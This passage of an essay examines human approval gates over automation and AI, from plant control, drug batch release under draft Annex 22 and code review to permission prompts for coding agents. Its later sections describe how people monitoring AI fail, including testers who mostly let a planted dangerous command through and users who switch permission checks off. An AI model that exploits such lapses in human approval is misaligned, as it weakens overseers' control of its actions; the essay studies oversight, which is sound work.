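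Checking an AI tool's output can take up most of the human time that remains after automation. ABB, a large supplier of control systems, reported that its AI tool saves 94 to 96% of the labour of turning a written description of a plant into control logic. That figure, from *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), excludes the time an engineer needs to check whether the logic does what the description means. This check takes an estimated median of 42.8 minutes per section of the description, compared with 5 minutes for correcting the AI's other errors. Adding the check to both the manual and automated totals reduces the saving to between 63 and 72%, and the check then accounts for about 90% of the remaining human work.

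The check is hard to drop because small errors can be serious. A wrong alarm threshold has no visible effect until the operator needs the alarm. The tool set 5 of 173 alarm parameters wrongly, either inventing a value or missing one in the description.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant, built at the German research institute Fraunhofer, with four levels of access: it can give advice, write code, compile it and load it into the controller. The engineer starts the compilation and must confirm each loading. In the demonstration, on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs, the engineer loads the program after it compiles successfully. That is adequate for sorting discs, but an engineer in a chemical plant who approved a program because it compiled would be relying on the check that let through about one faulty program in seven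 in the study by Chen and colleagues. Kersting and Benndorf note that judging whether the code works requires tests with real hardware or an expert's review.

### When a temporary gate can go

The manual entry at Yokkaichi was a temporary gate, meant to protect the tower until the plant had gathered enough evidence about the model to remove it. Management of change is a permanent gate, because the next change to a plant may be nothing like the earlier ones, and their success does not make it safe to skip the review.

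A temporary gate provides only limited evidence of safety. Suppose a model makes harmful recommendations at random, at an average rate of λ a month. The chance of seeing none in T months is e<sup>−λT</sup>, which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Six months without a harmful recommendation would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one every two months. Four years would rule out rates above one every 16 months. These limits are low enough to be useful for off-spec butadiene but far too high for explosions.

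A plant therefore shouldn't remove the gate just because the model has a clean record. That record can show that the model handles ordinary operation. Interlocks and other barriers independent of the model have to protect against rare disasters, and they must work quickly enough without anyone's approval. Yokkaichi had these barriers from the start, which is the main reason its six months could be enough to justify removing the gate.

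The trial should also cover the conditions in which the model will operate. A six-month trial cannot include every season, and the plant completed a full year of testing only after giving the model control of the equipment. That was defensible because operators could return to manual control within minutes and a bad batch would lose money but not endanger lives. A plant where errors are harder to reverse or more dangerous should wait until the trial has covered every season, or let the model control the equipment only in conditions already tested.

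Manual entry also leaves some of the model's effects untested. Nobody learns what a rejected recommendation would have done, and operators who type in two settings one after the other do not test what happens when the model moves both valves at once. A plant should therefore treat the first weeks of closed-loop control as a further trial and watch them more closely than routine operation. It should also decide beforehand when to restore the approval gate, such as after a drop in accuracy, a major modification to the plant or a new version of the model.

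These conditions are easier to meet for a controller than for a program that writes code. The Yokkaichi model does the same job on the same tower every day, so its past performance is a good guide to how it will perform tomorrow. A code-writing model gets a different job each time, and a long run of successful conveyor programs is little evidence that its first reactor program will work. After a long trial, a company could reasonably stop checking one narrow, repetitive kind of program, provided it still tested the code in a realistic simulator before loading it onto the controller. An engineer should still check control logic that is new to the plant before it is loaded.

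## Releasing medicines: sign-off by a named person

Under the US process safety rule, a chemical company chooses who authorises a change to its plant. Medicine makers in the EU have less choice, because a Qualified Person (QP) must certify every batch before anyone may sell it, even if the company has made the same product many times without trouble. Software may record the certification, but only a QP may give it.

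### What a Qualified Person certifies

A batch is the quantity of medicine from one production run, often several hundred thousand tablets. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the Qualified Person (QP) must ensure that the company made and checked each batch in line with national law, the marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice (GMP). The marketing authorisation is the product's licence, which fixes its ingredients, production method and required tests. GMP is the set of rules for running a medicine factory.

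EU law has required Qualified Persons (QPs) since 1975. They normally need a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and at least two years' practical experience. The QP signs a register for each batch, and government inspectors can read it. A member state can suspend a QP while it investigates a failure of duty.

The main evidence is the batch record. It lists the materials and machines used, the temperatures and times at each step, who did the work, the laboratory results, and every deviation from the plan. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) is the official guide to certification. A trade summary, *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, explains that the QP must fulfil a few duties personally but can delegate the work for 21 others, such as checks on starting materials. For those, the QP may rely on the company's quality system, with "on-going assurance that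 this reliance is well founded". A QP therefore relies largely on other people's checks when certifying a batch.

Deviations require more judgement. Suppose a dryer unexpectedly ran ten minutes longer than the authorisation allows. If the tablets still meet their registered specification, the QP may certify the batch once an assessment finds the risk negligible. If they fail it, the QP must not certify the batch, however harmless the cause looks. Until the QP decides, the batch stays in quarantine, either in a separate area or under a block in the warehouse software.

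The gate is this strict partly because patients cannot tell a good tablet from a bad one. Most tests also destroy the units they examine, so a laboratory tests only a few. A sterility test on a large batch of injections typically uses 20 containers. If one container in a thousand is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated one is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence by itself, and someone has to judge whether the factory made the batch properly. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a recall cannot recover tablets that patients have already swallowed.

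### Partial automation

Companies have automated much of the work that leads up to the signature. In review by exception, software checks the batch record and people look only at what it flags. Engineers set a rule for each entry, such as a permitted temperature range or a time limit for a step. The software compares every entry with its rule and lists missing values, results outside the limits, alarms and manual overrides. If a record has 4,000 entries and the software flags 12, the quality staff investigate those 12 and the QP decides whether the batch can still be released.

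Review now depends mostly on the rules. A company approves them once, and they determine what people see of every later batch. If a faulty sensor reports a normal temperature, the software has nothing to flag, much as Toyoda's loom could not detect that it was weaving the wrong pattern. The company therefore has to test the rules before relying on them and control any later changes.

Real-time release testing replaces some laboratory tests on the finished product with measurements made during production. For example, a sensor beside a tablet press can use infrared light to estimate how much active ingredient the tablets contain. An older variant, parametric release, applies to injections that a factory sterilises in their sealed containers. Records of the temperature, pressure and time in the steriliser replace the sterility test. That test has a 2% chance of catching the contamination in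 the example above, so good steriliser records are often better evidence.

A regulator must approve the substitution beforehand. If a real-time measurement then shows a failure, the company may not use a passing laboratory test to justify releasing the batch. The QP still certifies each batch, using the production measurements instead of the laboratory result.

AI can serve as an adviser in this arrangement. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, describe a "supervisory mode" in which AI makes recommendations and people make the final decision. They say this mode is common in batch release and in handling deviations.

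### What draft Annex 22 would allow

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicine inspectorates, published draft rules for AI in medicine factories. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers "critical" uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). A camera system that rejects cracked vials could qualify if nobody changes its model after testing.

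Generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use it for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

The two conditions do not fully explain this ban. A company that runs its own copy of a language model can freeze it and turn off random word choice, which makes its outputs largely repeatable. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives better grounds for caution. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is just more output and may not describe how it reached the answer. The probability it assigns to a word does not measure whether a statement is true. Drapeau also points out that a vendor may change the model without the customer noticing, which is the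 only one of these problems that running a frozen copy solves.

For the models that it does admit, the draft sets out a procedure:

1. An expert in the process describes the model's task and the inputs it will meet, including rare ones, and where relevant divides them into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect.
2. The expert sets the pass marks before testing starts. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
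3. The company tests the model on representative data that its developers have never seen. Where a small company cannot keep the two groups apart, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.
4. Reviewers check which features drove the model's decisions. This could expose a model that rejects vials because of a reflection from the lamp.
5. The company considers having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low.
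6. Once the model is in use, the company monitors its performance and watches for inputs unlike those in the tests. After any change to the model or the process, it must decide whether to retest, and must justify a decision not to.

The last step is stricter than the US process safety rule, under which a retrained model might pass as a "replacement in kind". The second step may be harder to follow. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate, so they have nothing to compare a model with. Visual inspection of injections is an exception, because manufacturers have had a method for measuring its error rate for more than 40 years.

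### The Knapp test

Injections can contain glass splinters, fibres or other particles, and their containers can be cracked. Inspectors traditionally hold each container against a black and a white background and reject it if they see a defect. They do not always agree, and the same inspector may reject a vial in the morning and accept it in the afternoon. In 1980, Julius Knapp and a colleague published a way of dealing with this inconsistency by treating the rejection of a container as a matter of probability.

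Suppose five inspectors each examine the same numbered vials ten times, without knowing their earlier verdicts. Each vial then has 50 verdicts, and the share that are rejections is its rejection probability. Vials that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine also inspects each vial ten times. The table gives invented results for six vials, though a real test would use far more.

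| Vial | Rejections by people, out of 50 | Probability | Rejections by machine, out of 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, glass splinter | 50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| B, dark fibre | 46 | 0.92 | 10 | 1.00 |
| C, cracked neck | 41 | 0.82 | 10 | 1.00 |
| D, small white particle | 37 | 0.74 | 5 | 0.50 |
| E, faint scratch | 27 | 0.54 | 9 | 0.90 |
| F, no known defect | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.10 |

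Vials A to D are in the reject zone. The people's score is the average of their probabilities for these four vials, (1.00 + 0.92 + 0.82 + 0.74) / 4 = 0.87. The machine's score on the same vials is (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.875, so it passes. Vial E does not count because people are divided about it. Vial F checks for a machine that passes by rejecting nearly everything. The machine rejects this vial more often than people do, which wastes good product and would count against the machine under a strict version of the test.

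The standard for "as good as a human" is now a detection rate of 0.87, which is lower than many people would guess. Inspectors at this level miss 13% of defects of a kind they usually notice. In a batch containing 500 vials with such defects, they would miss about 65 and the machine about 63.

The average also hides the machine's weakness on vial D, which it misses half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for people. If a supplier's new stoppers began to shed small white particles, replacing the inspectors would make the product worse, even though the machine passed the test. The subgroups in draft Annex 22 could prevent this if the company set a separate pass mark for each type of defect.

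The test also cannot reveal defects that both people and the machine overlook, because people's verdicts decide which vials count. It slightly favours the people, too, because vials they happened to reject unusually often may enter the reject zone and vials they happened to reject unusually rarely may drop out, both of which raise their score. Having people inspect the chosen vials again would give a fairer score for the machine to beat.

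### Measuring the person who checks the model

Under draft Annex 22, a company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only contributes to a decision that a person makes. In return, the company must include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's use, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". If the process is critical and the model has been lightly tested, someone may have to review or test every output.

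If staff used to misclassify 1% of deviations and a model misclassifies 4%, the reviewer must catch three out of four of the model's errors just to match the old error rate. A company that has not measured how many errors the reviewer catches cannot know whether that happens. Because it has also tested the model only lightly, it may not know the model's error rate either. It makes sense to measure the errors that remain after review.

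The clause applies only where the company has cut back on testing, so a company that tests its model fully could add a reviewer and call this human oversight without ever finding out whether the reviewer catches anything.

Reviewing results over time can reveal errors that no single review would. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to sort deviations by risk in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The client's quality team approved each classification, but a later comparison of the sites found that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the event low or medium, though some of these events should have been rated high.

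Every classification had looked plausible to the person who approved it. Even careful reviewers could easily have kept missing the pattern while checking them one at a time. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

### Whether to admit generative AI

The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The EU's medicines agency counted about 1,300 comments (EMA 2026, meeting notes). McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, reports 5,600. That could be the total for all three documents in the consultation, since the revised Annex 11, on computerised systems, drew about 2,900 alone (Paris 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*). Many respondents opposed a categorical ban on language models and wanted rules that depend on the risk of each use and the safeguards around it.

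McGhee summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting, on three options for regulators: keep the ban, allow language models in critical uses under human review, or allow them with technical guardrails. Alstrup questioned whether human review would work in practice, because people become less vigilant when the outputs they check are usually right, and large volumes make this worse.

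EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and on the second the drafting group met privately to review what the experts had said. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the workshop's questions, including how much human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of safeguards. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry or professional associations. The speaker on human oversight came from EFPIA, a drug industry association that had already joined others in asking EMA for more flexibility.

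Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban may not survive, but he stresses that this is his own reading and that EMA has not said so. In February EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, and EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of the year as the target for sending it to the Commission. By June, publication had slipped to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari wrote about it on 4 November. As of December 2026, therefore, the published proposal still bans generative AI in critical uses, but the ban is not yet in force.

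### Can one person vouch for a whole batch?

Alstrup's doubt about reviewing AI outputs applies to batch records too. If a QP certifies eight batches in an eight-hour day and each record has 300 pages, reading everything would leave 12 seconds per page, with no time to think about any deviation. Critics can fairly call such a signature a formality and say the real decisions are made earlier, by the people who run the tests, investigate the deviations and write the rules for the software.

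Defenders of personal certification can accept most of this description. Under Annex 16, the QP already relies on other people's work. The signature adds a person who has the authority to refuse, must be satisfied that the system behind the record deserves trust, and cannot blame a supplier or a program afterwards. Drapeau argues that people can share work with models but not a signature. He cites an April 2026 warning letter from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The United States has no QPs, but the company's staff were still responsible for what the AI had written.

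This is a good argument for having someone who answers for the batch, but much weaker evidence that the person will find errors. Someone with a career at stake has a strong reason to look, but may still be unable to spot a false statement in a fluent, well-organised report. Drapeau concedes this and proposes that companies test whether reviewers can find an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

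Drapeau bases his proposal on a trial that makers of sterile medicines already run. Operators carry out the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine, and the company then checks whether any microbes grow in it. The trial tests the room, the equipment and the people together, and one operator's poor technique can cause it to fail. Drapeau would likewise qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an AI system for a particular task, and reassess if any of these changed.

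A company could do this by planting known errors in practice records. If a reviewer found all 60 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate for errors of that kind was below 5%. A perfect score on 30 errors would rule out only miss rates above about 10%. If the vendor released a significant update every two months, the company would have to repeat the test six times a year for each reviewer.

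## Code review and change approval before AI wrote the code

Programmers have checked each other's work for more than fifty years, although software has no Qualified Person. The checks have become much lighter over that time. At IBM in the 1970s, four people met to go through a program line by line. By the 2010s, a typical change at Google was 24 lines long, and one colleague approved it within hours. Many teams elsewhere also stopped requiring separate approval from a manager or committee before release.

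### Fagan's inspections at IBM

In 1976, four years before Knapp published his test for vial inspectors, Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described how IBM inspected its programs. A team usually had four members: the programmer who had designed the program, the one who had coded it, a tester, and a moderator who ran the process and preferably came from an unrelated project. They worked through five steps:

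1. **Overview.** The designer explains the program to the others. A code inspection can skip this step.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone, with a checklist of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions. The moderator records each error with its type and severity, and nobody tries to solve it.
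4. **Rework.** The designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that every error has been dealt with. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

The inspection was a gate because a program could not move to the next stage until its author had fixed every known error. It also took a lot of time. For operating-system code, Fagan planned on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, four people spend a total of about 59 hours on a thousand lines, not including the time needed to fix errors.

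Fagan defined the efficiency of an inspection as the share of a product's errors that it found. Nobody can count all the errors, so in practice the total is those the inspection found plus those found later. In one systems project, inspections found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. In a program of 4,439 lines at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, or 82% of the total. Testing by the programmers found another 8 per thousand lines, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or the first six months of use.

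Inspections also seemed to save more than they cost, because fixing an error late cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. Aetna's two programmers needed 46.5 days, including the meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by the company's estimating software. In an IBM study, coding productivity rose by 23%, although a further inspection after the first tests took more time than it saved.

Fagan was reporting on his own employer's method and warned that the results were not representative of every situation. The 82% comes from one small program and is probably too high, because the total leaves out errors that nobody had run into after six months. Even so, it is an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch, which studies of the lighter methods that followed rarely provide.

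### From meetings to pull requests

Traditional code inspections required meetings, which were hard to arrange. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, cite a finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time an inspection took. Open-source programmers, scattered around the world, sent their changes to mailing lists instead, and anyone on the list could comment. Companies later built tools for the same kind of review.

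In a pull request, the reviewer works alone, at a convenient time, and reads only the changed lines. Comments appear beside the code, the author revises it, and the reviewer approves, often with the abbreviation LGTM, for "looks good to me". Nobody has to use a checklist, keep to a reading speed or play a particular role. The review isn't always a gate. Google requires an approval before a change enters its main code, but Microsoft's review tool, CodeFlow, let authors submit changes without one, according to Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*.

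### What reviewers find

For their 2013 study of Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 employees who reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as an overlooked special case. Another 29% suggested improvements that did not affect whether the code worked, such as making it easier to read or deleting unused lines.

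Interviewees said the hardest part of a review was understanding the change. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as requiring the most understanding of all the purposes of review. Someone who doesn't know the code can still complain about its formatting, and one senior developer had often seen reviewers do that while missing security problems.

The 14% figure is a poor measure of the value of review, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about layout. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded every change that a reviewer approved without comment.

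Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of 9 million changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016 and interviewed 12 employees. Fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one reviewer, the median review took under four hours from start to finish, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Most changes received no comment except the approval itself. A silent approval may come from a reviewer who read the change carefully and found no problems, or from one who barely looked.

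Sadowski and colleagues also asked engineers about a change they had recently put through review. All 44 who replied agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said that reviewers had found a bug. With so few replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. But Google's developers made some 20,000 changes every working day, so even 1% would mean reviewers caught bugs in 200 changes a day.

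Neither study measured a miss rate, because nobody knew how many bugs the changes contained.

### Review coverage and later defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether reviewed code has fewer defects after release, using four releases of three open-source projects. For each component (a directory of files), they measured review coverage, the share of changes that had been reviewed, and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They used regression to account for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and its number of occasional contributors. Higher coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in two releases but added no significant explanatory power in the other two.

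The gap in raw defect rates also varied between versions. In version 5.0 of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 18% of the fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the rest. In version 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%. Yet review coverage was significant in the regression only for version 5.0, where the raw gap was small. In version 5.1, the other factors in the regression apparently accounted for most of the difference.

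In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Krutauz and colleagues found only indirect links between review and defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to occur in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

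This is weak evidence against review, because the data contain so little unreviewed code. About 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0 had gone through review, and Chrome required it for every change. The studies can compare more and less thorough reviewing, but they can't show what would happen if a team stopped reviewing code.

### Four purposes of review

Reviewers can look for faults, improve the code, spread knowledge of it, and deter carelessness. These purposes do not all require a gate.

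Finding faults is the purpose that best suits a gate, because a fault does the least harm if someone finds it before the change takes effect. Improving the code is less urgent because a team could tidy it up after release, though I doubt busy developers would return to code that already works. Improvement was still the main reason for introducing review at Google, where one of the first employees wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand.

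Code review spreads knowledge just as well after a change is in use. At Microsoft, some developers added a whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer only to keep everyone informed. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Reviewing also introduced developers to many files they had never edited. Some open-source projects already use deferred review for trusted contributors, who merge first and receive comments later.

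Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that programmers keep to higher standards because they know their peers will look at their code. This deterrent effect produces no review comments, so comment counts like the one at Microsoft miss it, and none of these studies measured it. Deferred review could also deter carelessness, as long as programmers expect someone to do it.

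Only finding faults clearly needs a gate, and reviewers seem to do less of it than their colleagues expect.

### Peer review and change boards

A peer reviewer usually works on the same code as the author. In many large organisations, a manager or a change advisory board must also approve the release. Board members come from outside the team and may not understand what a change will do.

The best-known evidence on these boards comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book on software delivery by Forsgren, Humble and Kim. It compares approval arrangements on four measures: how long a finished change took to reach customers, how often the team released, how quickly it restored service after a failure, and what share of its changes failed. Outside approval was correlated with worse results on the first three measures and had no correlation with the share of failed changes. The book calls it "worse than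 having no change approval process at all". According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, while requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

The figures come from surveys by DORA, a research programme now at Google, in which people described both their organisation's practices and its results. By the time of the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), the programme had collected data from over 31,000 professionals in six years. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, that year's survey again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures.

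Even a survey of this size can't show whether boards prevent failures. Organisations often add approvals because their releases keep failing, as DORA points out. A bank with very old systems may have both a board and slow releases even if the board isn't the main cause of the delay. If boards tend to oversee riskier software, equal failure rates with and without a board could mean that boards work. Each respondent also reported both the process and the results, so someone frustrated by a board might describe both too negatively. Randomly assigning boards to some teams would help separate these explanations, but the surveys could only compare organisations as they were.

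*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The higher rate more likely reflects the complexity of major changes than any effect of the extra scrutiny they received.

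The approval rate is also ambiguous, because teams may prepare more carefully for a board or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which fits DORA's results. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year also did better, so formal control may have some value. Waiting for a board plausibly slows delivery, but the evidence that boards prevent no failures is much weaker.

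DORA recommends using peer review to satisfy separation of duties, which regulators often require, and leaving boards to coordinate teams and weigh business risks.

### Continuous deployment

DORA attributes the poor results of outside approval to changes piling up while they wait and then going out together. If each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, the average in the FCA's sample, a release of 50 independent changes has a 55% chance (1 − 0.984<sup>50</sup>) of including at least one that does. Releasing them one at a time doesn't reduce the average number of bad changes, but it lets engineers see which change caused an incident and revert it without losing the other 49.

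Under continuous deployment, every change that passes the automated checks goes to customers without anyone approving the release. Amazon's pipeline works this way once a colleague has reviewed the code. The argument for it is that small changes are easier to understand and to identify as the cause of a fault, and automated tests catch many faults within minutes. Staged rollout limits how many customers a remaining fault reaches, and a fast revert limits how long it affects them.

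Suppose a faulty change would otherwise affect every customer for four hours. If a staged rollout exposes only 1% of customers and a revert ends the problem after ten minutes, the harm, measured in customer-hours, falls by a factor of 2,400. A manager who caught half of all faulty changes before release would only halve the average harm.

That calculation assumes that the fault sets off an alarm and that a revert can undo the damage. If a shop's refunds are 2% too low, months may pass before anyone notices, and reverting a change doesn't make leaked passwords secret again. A human approver might catch such faults, though the studies of review give little reason to rely on this.

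Survey results favor frequent release. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary of DORA's work, reports that the best teams deployed many times a day and had failure rates below 15%, compared with 46 to 60% for the weakest. But good tests could explain both the speed and the low failure rate, so a team that dropped approval without having good tests might just release its faults sooner.

### What depended on a human author

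Staged rollout and automatic reverts respond to error rates, so they work the same way whoever wrote the code. Other parts of the case for continuous deployment relied on the assumption that a person had written and understood the change.

Small changes kept review manageable partly because people could write only a limited number of them. The median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Coding agents can write more, and splitting their output into smaller changes does not reduce the total amount reviewers have to read.

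Tests depended on somebody knowing what the code should do. A developer who misunderstood a request could put the same mistake into both the code and its tests, but a colleague could still ask what the developer had intended. When an AI system makes the same mistake in both, as with the gripper program, nobody may have thought about the special cases.

Peer reviewers relied on the author as well. At Microsoft, they talked to the author in person in 20 to 40% of cases. They could also consider the author's experience when deciding how closely to look. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they gave less weight to an author's track record and familiarity with the code when the author was an AI. For an AI's pull request, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with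 28.5% for a person's. These are self-reports, and the practitioners' actual habits may be less careful.

The deterrent effect of code review depended on authors caring what their colleagues thought. A coding agent has no reputation on the team to protect. The developer who submits its code does, but may not have read it closely enough to notice the flaws that would embarrass them.

Someone also has to repair the fault after a revert. An author who wrote 24 lines that morning can often guess the cause from the error message. If an AI system wrote those lines and nobody read them, the revert still restores the service, but a person or another AI system has to work out what the change was meant to do before repairing the fault.

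## Why people approve what they should stop

A reviewer usually makes one decision about a pull request, after the change is finished. A coding agent's user can face dozens of decisions while the agent works, if it stops before each command and waits for permission. These permission prompts are also approval gates. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 stopped it. Decades of research on people who monitor machines gave reason to expect a poor result, though perhaps not one this poor.

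### Long watches, rare targets and helpful machines

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in small steps round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more of the double steps. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

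Rarity alone also makes people miss things, even when they can look for as long as they like. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to dismiss doubtful shapes more readily.

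Experts also seem to miss more problems at work when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew the later session was a test, but they are unlikely to have tried less hard when they thought the patients were real.

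Dangerous commands may be very rare, and people are more likely to miss rare things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People also rely on a machine's suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students used a simple flight simulator, some of them with an automatic aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce a few events that were visible on the instruments. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed similar research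 and found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Writing about process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they don't know how to automate. Typically, an operator has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. That is the hardest part of the old job, and automation has removed the daily practice that made people good at it.

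Bainbridge gave the example of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator does it smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Knowledge also fades with disuse. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. At Yokkaichi, the people who first supervised the AI model had adjusted the same valves by hand, but new recruits will get far less of that practice.

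A company may also install a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Some plants had operators write down readings to keep them alert. This demands more of them than clicking "approve" does, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Permission before every command

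Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that when the company introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which might list the files in a folder or delete them. Someone supervising an agent therefore answers prompts for hours, nearly all about harmless commands, from a machine that is usually right. They may be doing other work at the same time. Because the agent now types the commands, they also get less practice at judging what a command will do.

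Approval prompts do little to help people judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several kinds of approval and finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give people the least information. Prompts for file edits, by contrast, often show exactly which lines will change.

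In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers described how they approve the actions of coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. The figure was almost the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The sample was not representative. Heavy users may also both hear about more problems and see more prompts, which could explain the gap, but it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

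According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

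### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

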